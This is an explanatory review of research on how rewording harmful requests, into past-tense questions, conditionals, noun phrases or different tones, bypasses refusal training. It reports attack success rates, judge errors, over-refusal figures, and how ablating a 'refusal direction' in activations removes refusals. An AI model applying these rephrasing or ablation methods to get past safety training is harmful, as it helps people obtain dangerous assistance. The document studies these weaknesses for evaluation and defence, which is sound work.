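# Why refusal training in language models can be bypassed: the role of how a request is phrased

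## How models are trained to refuse, and how failures are measured

Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. It works well on requests that resemble the training examples and less well on others. A model may decline a request phrased as a command and then answer the same request phrased as a question about the past. Researchers use the term "jailbreak" for any input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to decline. Some jailbreaks are strings of nonsense characters that a computer search finds after thousands of tries, but changing a request's grammar takes almost no effort. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, point out that ordinary users vary their phrasing without meaning to get around anything. Such cases suggest that refusal training leaves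 a bias, so that the model responds partly to familiar phrasing and not only to harm.

### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model is first trained to predict text, a step called pretraining. Its developers split a large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's weights so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this step. Researchers often study refusal in the Olmo 3 models because the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models.

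Next-token prediction does not reward helpful or safe answers. A model that has only been pretrained may follow a question with a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* as a mismatch between predicting web pages and doing what a user asks.

Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, is supposed to close the gap. It relies on a chat template, a fixed layout in which special markers show where the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin, so the model can tell question from answer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which reruns the recipe of the earlier OLMo 2, uses the same template in both of its post-training stages. Anything the model learns about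 refusing in those stages is about text in the user's part of the template.

The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the quantity to minimise as the sum, over all examples, of −log p(a | s, u), where s is the system prompt (the standing instructions), u is the user's message and a is the target answer. When u is harmful, a is a refusal. Refusals make up a small part of the training data. In Olmo 3's data, three safety collections supply about 110,000 of the 2.1 million SFT examples, or 5%, according to the breakdown reprinted in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

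Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of model outputs. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, the SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts. Hired labellers then ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm called PPO raised the probability of answers that the reward model scored highly. If labellers rank a polite refusal above a harmful answer, the reward model learns to score the refusal higher, and the language model learns to produce it.

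Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets a similar effect without a separate reward model, as *InstructionCP* (2024) explains in its short history of these methods. Each training example holds a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. With π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of it from before this stage, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

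where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls when the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. In a safety pair, the preferred answer is typically a refusal and the rejected one complies. Recipes differ a good deal in how many such pairs they contain. For Olmo 3 the safety collections supply about 27,000 of 150,000 pairs. OLMo 2's mix of 378,301 pairs has no source with a safety label at all, though some pairs reuse safety prompts from the SFT data.

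More recent pipelines often add another round of reinforcement learning. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The developers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and discarded prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because a prompt provides no training signal when every answer earns the same reward. As a result, if the model always complies with harmful requests phrased a certain way, this round will never correct it.

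In Olmo 3, at least, most refusal behavior appears after SFT. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) scored twelve 7B versions of the model on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. On the Instruct branch, that rate fell to 3.0% after SFT, rose after DPO, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Because the data and the objective both change between stages, these results do not show which method is better at teaching refusal.

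As Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, developers cannot include every rewording of every harmful request in these stages, so refusal has to generalise from a few examples per harm. They cite work in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages, which makes it more surprising that putting a request in the past tense so often bypasses this training.

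### Refusal bias

Take a harmless request. "Write a recipe for lentil soup", "How do people make lentil soup?" and "If someone wanted to make lentil soup, how would they go about it?" ask for the same thing in three grammatical forms. Now let the content be something a model ought to refuse. Refusal bias is a difference in refusal rate between requests with the same content and different form. For a content c and two forms,

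B(c) = P(refuse | c, form 1) − P(refuse | c, form 2)

The probabilities are over a chat model's random sampling of answers, since the model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. Researchers estimate B by putting the content of many requests into both forms, sampling answers to each, and averaging the results.

The difficult part is holding c fixed. Klerings and colleagues started from requests in the imperative, had a language model write seven other grammatical versions of each, and inspected samples by hand. The past-tense versions may still differ in content, because a question about how people once did something can be read as a request for history. A model that treats such a question more leniently may have understood it correctly. This concern applies much less to the passive voice.

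A bias of zero does not make a model safe, since a model that refuses nothing has no refusal bias either.

Social bias in refusal is a separate problem, in which the form of the request stays the same but the person changes. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), cited by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, found that refusals vary with the demographic group in question. Over-refusal, also a separate problem, means declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. A model can over-refuse equally across all forms.

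Training a model on too many refusals can make it refuse harmless requests. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on mixtures with different proportions of refusals. The model refused 6% of borderline harmless requests when refusals made up 2% of the mixture, and 61% when they made up 30%. This may happen partly because the safety data lack harmless examples. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), safety data without added harmless examples pair short task requests almost exclusively with refusals, so a model can learn to treat the form of a request as a sign of danger. A study of refusal bias therefore needs to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses more of everything will look like an improvement.

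### Benchmarks and judges

Much of the evidence on phrasing rests on two sets of requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced JBB-Behaviors, which contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories from OpenAI's usage policy, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For instance, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its harmless partner asks for a description of businesses that have misused donations. The harmless partners are used to measure over-refusal. Of two open models from 2023, Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them and Vicuna refused 9%. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some partners are borderline, so refusing them is not always a mistake. Models refuse clearly innocent requests far less often. In Klerings and colleagues' tests, Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) refused 35% of the harmless partners and none of 60 everyday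 requests.

The other set is HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues assembled in 2023 from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their policies. It has 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories, and no matching set of harmless ones. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that score 5. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the same set, but reports a "harmfulness rate" only for plain requests and an "attack success rate" (ASR) when someone is attacking the model. ASR is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

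Some lists of "harmful" requests include ones that are not clearly harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined another set of 160 requests, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests under "political activities".

Because there are thousands of answers to check, a program, called a judge, nearly always decides whether each one is harmful. The crudest judge counts an answer as harmful if it lacks stock refusal phrases. This misclassifies harmless answers that are worded differently, although Llama-2-7B-Chat did open 96% of its answers on HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 answers. The phrase-matching judge matched the experts' verdict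 56% of the time, while Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, prompted as judges, matched it about 90% of the time. Llama Guard, a model built for moderation, missed 61% of the harmful answers.

Agreement of 90% may still not be enough for comparing two phrasings. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

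expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge errs in different directions. The same formula applies to one model tested with two grammatical forms. If the judge errs differently on answers to past-tense questions than on answers to commands, this can create an apparent difference in refusal rates or hide a real one.

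In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to eight judges, which sorted them into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the judge. Small judges tended to classify harmful answers as evasion when they were written as fiction or history. Llama-3.1-8B confirmed only 3 of the 45 past-tense answers that the reference judge had marked as compliant. Qwen3-8B confirmed about a third of compliant answers overall but 8 of 10 where the prompt had opened with demonstrations, so its errors depended on the form of the request. Bin Safi recommends reporting non-refusal alongside compliance, because non-refusal varied much less between judges in relative terms.

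Other audits found judges less reliable. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), several judges did barely better than chance at matching human labels on answers from attacked models. The sample included only answers that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded easy refusals, so the result describes hard cases rather than typical answers. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom change a verdict when given a different definition of harm, so a careful rubric may affect verdicts less than its writer hopes.

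Klerings and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if a judge called WildGuard marked it as both compliant and harmful. They checked 120 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 91.7%. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard had mislabeled a compliant answer as a refusal, so their success rates are more likely too low than too high. However, the 120 answers were spread over many models and eight forms, which left too few to tell whether the error is the same for each form.

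### Repeated attempts

ASR@k counts a request as a success if any of k attempts gets a harmful answer. *Mood Matters* uses ASR@10, which allows ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10% and ten attempts, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Measuring success over ten attempts (ASR@10) can exaggerate or hide differences between forms. Suppose a command succeeds 2% of the time and a conditional question 10%, a gap of 8 percentage points. Over ten attempts, the rates become 18% and 65%, and the gap grows to 47 points. But two forms that succeed 50% and 90% of the time per attempt both end up above 99.9%, so the difference almost disappears. With ten attempts, small differences grow if the per-attempt rates are below roughly 23% and shrink if they are above it. ASR@10 is a fair model of a determined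 user who keeps trying, but a poor guide to how often an ordinary user, asking once, will get a harmful answer.

The formula also assumes that every request has the same p, but real requests differ. An average of 10% could mean that ten requests in a hundred always succeed and the other ninety never do, in which case ten attempts still give 10%. So 65% is the highest success rate that ten attempts can give at that average. For example, in 2024 Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured GPT-4o's success rate on past-tense requests as 57% after one attempt and 88% after twenty. If every request had a 57% chance, practically all of them would have succeeded within twenty attempts, so some must have had a chance close to zero. The 88% figure also comes from only one judge. On the same test, the Llama-3-70B judge gave 65% and the phrase-matching judge 73%.

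Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have a reported ASR@10 of 18%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this problem was worst for an attack that samples many answers and keeps the one most likely to be harmful. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful.

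Comparisons between forms should use the same k for each. Chouldechova and colleagues found a well-known paper that compared the best of 392 answers under one method with a single answer under another. They also sent each of the 160 requests from the doubtful list to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times, with no jailbreak and with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. Repeated sampling alone therefore came close to the 88% that the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored on that model in an earlier study.

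### Black-box and white-box studies

The methods described so far need only a model's inputs and outputs, so researchers call these black-box studies. They can establish that a refusal bias exists, how large it is and which models have it, and they work on commercial models whose weights are secret. They cannot establish why the bias exists. When a model answers a harmful question phrased in the conditional, its output doesn't show whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and failed to act on it.

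A white-box study reads or changes the model's internal activations or weights. Reading alone shows only correlation, because a simple classifier may be able to pick out harmful requests from the activations even if that information doesn't affect whether the model refuses. Changing the activations is a stronger test. In a method called steering, researchers add or remove one chosen direction in the activations and check whether refusals appear or disappear. If they do, that direction influences refusal in that model. Adding an arbitrary direction can also change the response to a borderline request, so the experiment needs random directions as a control.

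White-box work covers fewer models because it requires open weights, and the most detailed of it tends to use small models. Klerings and colleagues ran their behavioural test on 16 models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they ran their main causal experiment on one model with 2 billion and repeated it on two with 7 and 8 billion. Even a clear causal result inside a finished model does not show how the mechanism arose. Finding that out takes another kind of experiment, in which researchers change the phrasing of the safety examples, train again and compare the two models.

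## How the grammar of a request changes the refusal rate

### Past and future tense

The best-known evidence that grammar affects refusal is a 2024 experiment with the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, all of them commands, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each one into a question about the past. For example, "Write a recipe for lentil soup" might become "How did people make lentil soup?" They reworded each request 20 times, got an answer to each rewording, and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 answers was harmful. They then repeated the experiment with questions about the future.

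The table gives their success rates in per cent. The first figure in each cell is GPT-4's verdict and the second is Llama-3 70B's.

| Model (all 2024 or earlier) | Direct request | Past-tense question | Future-tense question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 / 0 | 27 / 9 | 11 / 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 / 0 | 53 / 25 | 5 / 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 / 0 | 74 / 47 | 25 / 12 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 / 0 | 74 / 51 | 59 / 45 |
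| Phi-3-Mini | 6 / 5 | 82 / 41 | 39 / 21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 / 1 | 83 / 66 | 42 / 25 |
| GPT-4o | 1 / 1 | 88 / 65 | 61 / 47 |
| R2D2 | 23 / 21 | 98 / 56 | 94 / 65 |
| o1-mini | 3 / 3 | 84 / 50 | 45 / 28 |
| o1-preview | 2 / 2 | 78 / 50 | 56 / 42 |

Phrasing requests in the past tense raised the success rate on every model, whichever judge scored the answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rate for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, rose from 1% to 88%. The 1% seems to come from a single attempt, so it is fairer to compare it with the 57% success rate of the first past-tense attempt.

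Llama-3 8B was the most resistant to rephrased requests. It was also the only model run with a system prompt written to encourage refusals, so its training may not fully explain the result.

Developers trained the open model R2D2 to resist the nonsense strings that a computer search produces, but that training did little against a change of tense. GPT-4o has a similar weakness. Strings that other researchers found by searching on the open model Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o, by the Llama-3 judge. Past-tense rewording worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently blocked the older method without making the model more robust to ordinary rewording.

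At least by GPT-4's judgments, future-tense questions bypassed refusals less often than past-tense ones. The success rate fell most, proportionally, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 53% with the past tense to 5% with the future tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. They did not test these explanations against each other, but fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense refusals closed the gap for that tense. The prompt for generating future-tense versions in their appendix specifies the past tense, presumably by mistake, so the appendix doesn't show how they worded the real prompt.

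The two o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Changing the tense still worked on 78% of requests to o1-preview, even though OpenAI had also trained that reasoning on its usage policies. The summaries of the model's reasoning often included a note that the request might be harmful, but the model then treated it as a historical question and answered. However, the answers tended to be less useful to an attacker. For example, when the original request was for an article, the model might give general advice on writing one. The rate was 50% according to the Llama-3 judge, whose instructions require specific details.

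OpenAI had also placed an input filter in front of these models to block suspicious requests before they reach the model. The filter had the same weakness as the models, blocking 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

On most models, putting a request in the past tense nearly always worked for hacking, economic harm, fraud and government decisions, but it worked less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more telltale words, which would be enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. They also noticed that the method worked less well for very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. This may be another reason for the difference. A model asked how people once wrote such poems may describe them instead of writing one, so the attempt can fail without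 a refusal.

### Eight grammatical forms

Turning a command into a past-tense question changes both its tense and its mood, the grammatical category that separates commands from questions and statements. The 2024 experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Klerings and colleagues separated the two in August 2026 by including a present-tense question among their eight forms. Any difference in refusal rate between a command and a present-tense question isn't due to tense, while any further difference between the present-tense and past-tense questions is.

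The most detailed results are for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from 2024. For each form, the table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests the model answered and how many of the 100 paired harmless requests it refused. The model generated one response per request, always choosing the most probable next token. The examples are harmless illustrations of each form.

| Form | Harmless example | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
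|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Write a recipe for lentil soup. | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | I would like a recipe for lentil soup. | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | How is lentil soup made? | 10 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | How do people make lentil soup? | 11 | 16 |
| Future-tense question | How will people make lentil soup? | 12 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | How did people make lentil soup? | 17 | 17 |
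| Noun phrase | The preparation of lentil soup | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | If someone wanted to make lentil soup, how would they do it? | 24 | 8 |

In this model, a past-tense question gains 17 points over a command. Changing the command to a present-tense question accounts for 11 of those points, and the past tense adds the other six, which is a small difference on 100 requests. The future tense adds only one point to the present-tense question. If larger models behave the same way, much of the effect Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured came from phrasing the request as a question, and their future-tense results may reflect little else.

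The statement is the only non-command form that the model usually refused, 98 times out of 100. This result doesn't quite fit the term "syntactic vulnerability", which Klerings and colleagues define as a failure to refuse harmful requests that are not phrased as commands. The forms that bypass refusal are questions, noun phrases and conditionals, which leave open whether the user wants what they describe, while statements and commands make that plain.

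Gemma-2 2B refused 100 harmful and 25 harmless requests phrased as commands, but only 90 and eight phrased as passive questions. It was therefore more inclined to refuse commands whether or not they were harmful. The difference between harmful and harmless refusals, a simple measure of how well the model separates the two, was larger for passive questions (82) than for commands (75). Some of the refusal bias in this model is thus a change in its general tendency to refuse, and need not mean that the model is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. By contrast, when requests changed from present to past tense, refusals of harmful requests fell by six while refusals of harmless ones rose by one.

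### The comparison of sixteen models

Klerings and colleagues then ran all eight forms on 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two sizes from each of eight families. The conditional had the highest ASR@10 on every model, exceeding the command by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B).

Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek families, the larger model had the wider gap.

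Picking the worst of seven alternatives would produce some gap by chance even if grammar made no difference. To allow for this, the group resampled the 100 requests 10,000 times, picked the worst form again each time, and still found a gap in all 16 models. The same form was also the worst in all 16 models, which would be very unlikely if the ranking were due to chance.

Much of the size of these gaps comes from allowing ten attempts. For Gemma-2 2B, which was not one of the 16, the gap between command and conditional was 24 points with a single answer and 60 points with ten. Someone who asks once should expect a smaller difference than the published range.

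A more serious worry is that the models may have been trained on the commands. The 100 requests have been public since 2024, and some are older, whereas the other seven versions were new. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues raised this possibility in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024). They sent each request in its original wording 100 times to GPT-4o, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 72B, and at most three of the 100 requests ever got a harmful answer. Three other models, two of them from 2023, gave harmful answers to between 40 and 70. Familiarity with particular sentences may therefore explain part of the gap between the commands and the other versions. It can't explain all of it, because the statements were also new and Gemma-2 2B refused nearly all of them.

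### Paraphrase and tone

If models are used to the original sentences, any rewording might get past refusal training, whatever its grammar. As a baseline for a different method, Addepalli and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,000 plain paraphrases of each of the 100 requests and sent them to several models. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the original requests, but it answered at least one paraphrase harmfully for 67 of the 100.

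It took a thousand tries to get that result, which sounds as bad as the past-tense one. On average, only 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases worked, or about 2%, while a single past-tense question to the same model worked 57% of the time. The two studies used different judges and sampling settings, and they may have tested different versions of GPT-4o, but a 25-fold gap is too large for those differences to explain. Grammar, or something that changes along with it, matters far more than rewording in itself.

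The kinds of harmful requests that were harder to get through in the past tense also tended to be harder to get through by paraphrasing. Under a stricter rule that required a paraphrase to work in at least three of four tries, paraphrasing succeeded with GPT-4 on 80% of hacking requests but only 20% of harassment requests and 10% of disinformation requests. Harassment and disinformation requests therefore seem harder to reword successfully in general, not just in the past tense.

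Rewording also changes how models treat harmless requests. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts that look somewhat risky, arranged in groups of close paraphrases. Models sometimes refused one wording and accepted another from the same group. A model's refusal rate was a poor indicator of its consistency. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused just under 5% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

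Their measure of inconsistency compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted, and it rises when the model's token embeddings and probabilities differ between them. A high score could simply mean that the prompts were less alike than they looked. The work is good evidence that such reversals happen, but it doesn't identify which changes in wording cause them.

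People can also change the tone of a request without changing what they ask for. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote 512 harmful requests in eleven styles, including fearful, curious, polite and threatening, and tested them on 16 models. The rate of harmful responses rose most for Llama-3.2 3B, from 7% to 64.5% on one of their three sets of requests. On that set, the rate also rose for commercial models, from 9% to 28% for GPT-4o mini and from 14% to 28.5% for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 flagship. On another set, Grok 4's rate barely changed.

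These figures probably exaggerate the effect of tone. On this set, rewritten requests succeeded 36% of the time when averaged over the 16 models, but no single style averaged more than 14%. The most likely explanation is that the 36% figure counts a request as a success if any of the eleven styles worked, while the original wording had only one try. If the averages are comparable, most styles did worse than the unstyled requests, which succeeded about 10% of the time. Curious, fearful and compassionate requests did slightly better, at 12% to 14%. Angry, scolding, threatening and passive-aggressive requests succeeded less than 5% of the time, so a hostile tone seems to make models more likely to refuse.

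### Multiple-choice questions

Turning a request into a multiple-choice question alters it more than any change of tense or tone, because the model only has to pick an answer. In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) wrote two versions of each safety question, covering five topics that included privacy and fairness. One version was open-ended, and the other offered a safe answer alongside harmful ones they had obtained by jailbreaking a model. They gave both versions to 14 chat models from 2023.

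Every model scored at least 85% on the open-ended questions, and the average was 95%. The average fell to 51% on the multiple-choice versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only four points, but Baichuan2-7B fell from 97% to 20% and MOSS-SFT from 95% to 11%.

Small models are often poor at multiple choice, so Wang and colleagues ran a control with 100 science questions, also in both versions. On these questions, the average fell only from 82% to 76%. They conclude that the weaker models had learned what a safe answer sounds like without learning to tell safe content from harmful content.

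The science questions are a slightly weaker control than they appear, because they may have been scored less strictly than the safety questions. For the safety questions, the researchers shuffled the options and gave credit only if the model chose correctly every time. The paper doesn't describe doing this for the science questions. A model that always picks the first option would score zero on the safety questions but could still do passably on the science questions. Some of the lowest safety scores may reflect this kind of inconsistency. The results for Baichuan2-13B are harder to explain this way, since it scored 66% on multiple-choice science and 45% on multiple-choice safety, after a perfect score on the open-ended safety questions.

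A follow-up experiment more firmly supports the claim that safety training stays tied to the format used in training. The researchers fine-tuned two of the weakest models to answer the open-ended questions with the text of the safe option. Both then scored 100% on those questions, but on the multiple-choice versions, one improved from 17% to 29% and the other fell from 11% to 7%.

These results are about whether safety training carries over from one form to another. They don't measure how often multiple-choice wording gets past refusal, because choosing the wrong option is not the same as complying with a harmful request.

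### Is the reworded request a milder one?

A sceptic could read nearly everything above as evidence of good judgement rather than bias, because the rephrased requests differ in content as well as form. "Write a social media post urging people to plant trees" is a request for a post, while "How did people urge others to plant trees?" is a request for an account of what people did. If the topic were something dangerous, a sensible model might well refuse to write the post but provide the account.

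*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. The study is mainly about a sales technique in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and follows up with a smaller one. For the study, Jordan collected requests that six commercial models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. In 265 cases, Jordan also sent the model a version that asked for an explanation of the same topic instead, and repeated it until the model had received it four times. The model never refused this version in 263 of the 265 cases. If the change had made no difference, Jordan would have expected about 29 such cases.

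That is an enormous effect, and it appears in models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol. What a request asks the model to provide clearly matters a great deal. But the requests were only harmless or controversial, because Jordan excluded plainly harmful ones from this experiment. They were also deliberately borderline, meaning the models already answered them some of the time. The experiment didn't test changing the wording while keeping the thing requested the same, so we can't say how much of the effect came from asking for something milder and how much from asking in different words.

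Rephrasing a request can also raise the refusal rate. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) rewrote commands to commit research misconduct as questions about whether it would be acceptable. A harmless equivalent would be to change "Write the methods section in the present tense" to "Is it acceptable to write the methods section in the present tense?" Across eight models, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. The sample was small (32 rewritten requests), but the estimated rise of 36 points has a 95% confidence interval of 30 to 42.

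So a question can also get more refusals than a command, depending on what it asks for. In this case, the answers counted as refusals probably include many that simply said the practice is not acceptable, which is a helpful reply to the question. Together with Jordan's result, this makes it hard to believe that models respond to the question form itself.

Rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past can get a model to supply material it refuses to supply when asked directly, not just a mild historical account. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-4 and Llama-3 grade each answer against the original request. They instructed Llama-3 to mark an answer as safe unless it contained harmful content and specific details that addressed the request. By that standard, GPT-4o still gave harmful answers to 65% of requests and Gemma-2 9B to 51%.

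The one weakness in this reply is that judge errors accumulate over 20 attempts. Wrongly flagging just 5% of harmless answers would be enough to produce a success rate of 64%. The 57% success rate on the first attempt against GPT-4o doesn't have this problem, but it comes from the GPT-4 judge, which counted more successes than the other judge. The true rate for a single attempt could be well below 57%, but the judge would have to be implausibly bad for it to be as low as the 1% for direct requests.

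The other studies provide less evidence about whether answers delivered what the original command asked for. Klerings and colleagues counted only answers that were both compliant and harmful, which excludes harmless history lessons, but a harmful answer could still differ from what the command requested. Addepalli and colleagues had their judge compare each answer with the paraphrase, so an answer could count as a success even if the paraphrase asked for something milder than the original.

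The sceptic is right that milder answers explain part of the effect. Some past-tense answers really were milder, notably those from the o1 models, and the gap between the two judges suggests there were others. The objection applies most to the step from command to question, which often turns "write this" into "how does one write this?", and in Gemma-2 2B that step had the larger effect. But a model that reads a question as historical can give the history without working details, so the objection does not excuse including them. An experiment could measure how much of the effect remains by changing the grammar of harmful requests, keeping the thing requested the same, and grading every answer against the original request. Jordan lists a paraphrase control of this kind as future work.

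### Newer models

Most of these figures describe models that have since been replaced. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest in the 16-model comparison, such as Olmo 3 and Apertus, are open models from 2025. A search found no comparable tests of grammatical form on the leading chat models of 2026. The closest is a test on image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that past-tense wording got current systems, including GPT-Image-2, to produce harmful images, and that it worked better than future-tense wording.

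In the misconduct study, the refusals of eight chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still depended heavily on how openly a request described the misconduct. On average they refused 85% of the most openly worded requests and 33% of the most disguised ones. The models varied widely, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least likely to help with requests it had identified as misconduct and GPT-4o the most likely.

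Meguimtsop and Acuna also asked the same models, in separate conversations, whether fulfilling each request would amount to misconduct. For the most disguised requests, the models answered yes 91% of the time. They could evidently recognise the problem when asked about it, but their replies alone can't show whether they also recognised it while writing the answer.

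## What happens inside the model when it refuses

Whether a model recognises harm while writing an answer depends on what it computes between reading the request and producing the first word. Researchers study this computation in open models with the white-box methods described earlier.

### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and another component, the MLP, processes each token separately and adds the result. Researchers call the list for one token at one layer an activation and treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the difference between two activations has a direction in that space.

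Attention heads draw only on the current token and earlier ones, so only activations at or after the request's last token can reflect all of it. The same few chat-template markers follow every request, and the activation at the last marker determines how the reply begins.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched these markers for a signal that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference of the means:

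r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Averaging removes much of the variation between individual instructions and leaves the difference between the two groups. Each combination of layer and template marker gives its own r. The researchers tested every candidate r on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else. They call it the refusal direction.

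They then tested r in two ways. When they added r to the activations at one layer, models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the part of every activation that lay along r, models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Both effects appeared in all 13 models they tried, all open models from 2023 and 2024 with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

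These tests show that the direction affects whether the models refuse, but not what it represents. Because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, r could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two, and the yoga reply is consistent with all three.

### More than one direction

Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation method to search for other directions that pass the same two tests. They found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Any positively weighted mixture of the directions in a set also controlled refusal, although the larger sets worked less reliably, especially in small models.

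Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. So Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that keep their strength when another is removed, and found several. Each had a weaker effect than the original refusal direction. But in Gemma-2 2B, removing four of them together had a larger effect than removing the original, so refusal in that model evidently has some redundancy.

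Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests too vague to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2 9B, the similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6.

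Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The style of the refusals varied with the direction, and some cited a policy while others asked for missing context. Removing the safety direction largely ended refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities.

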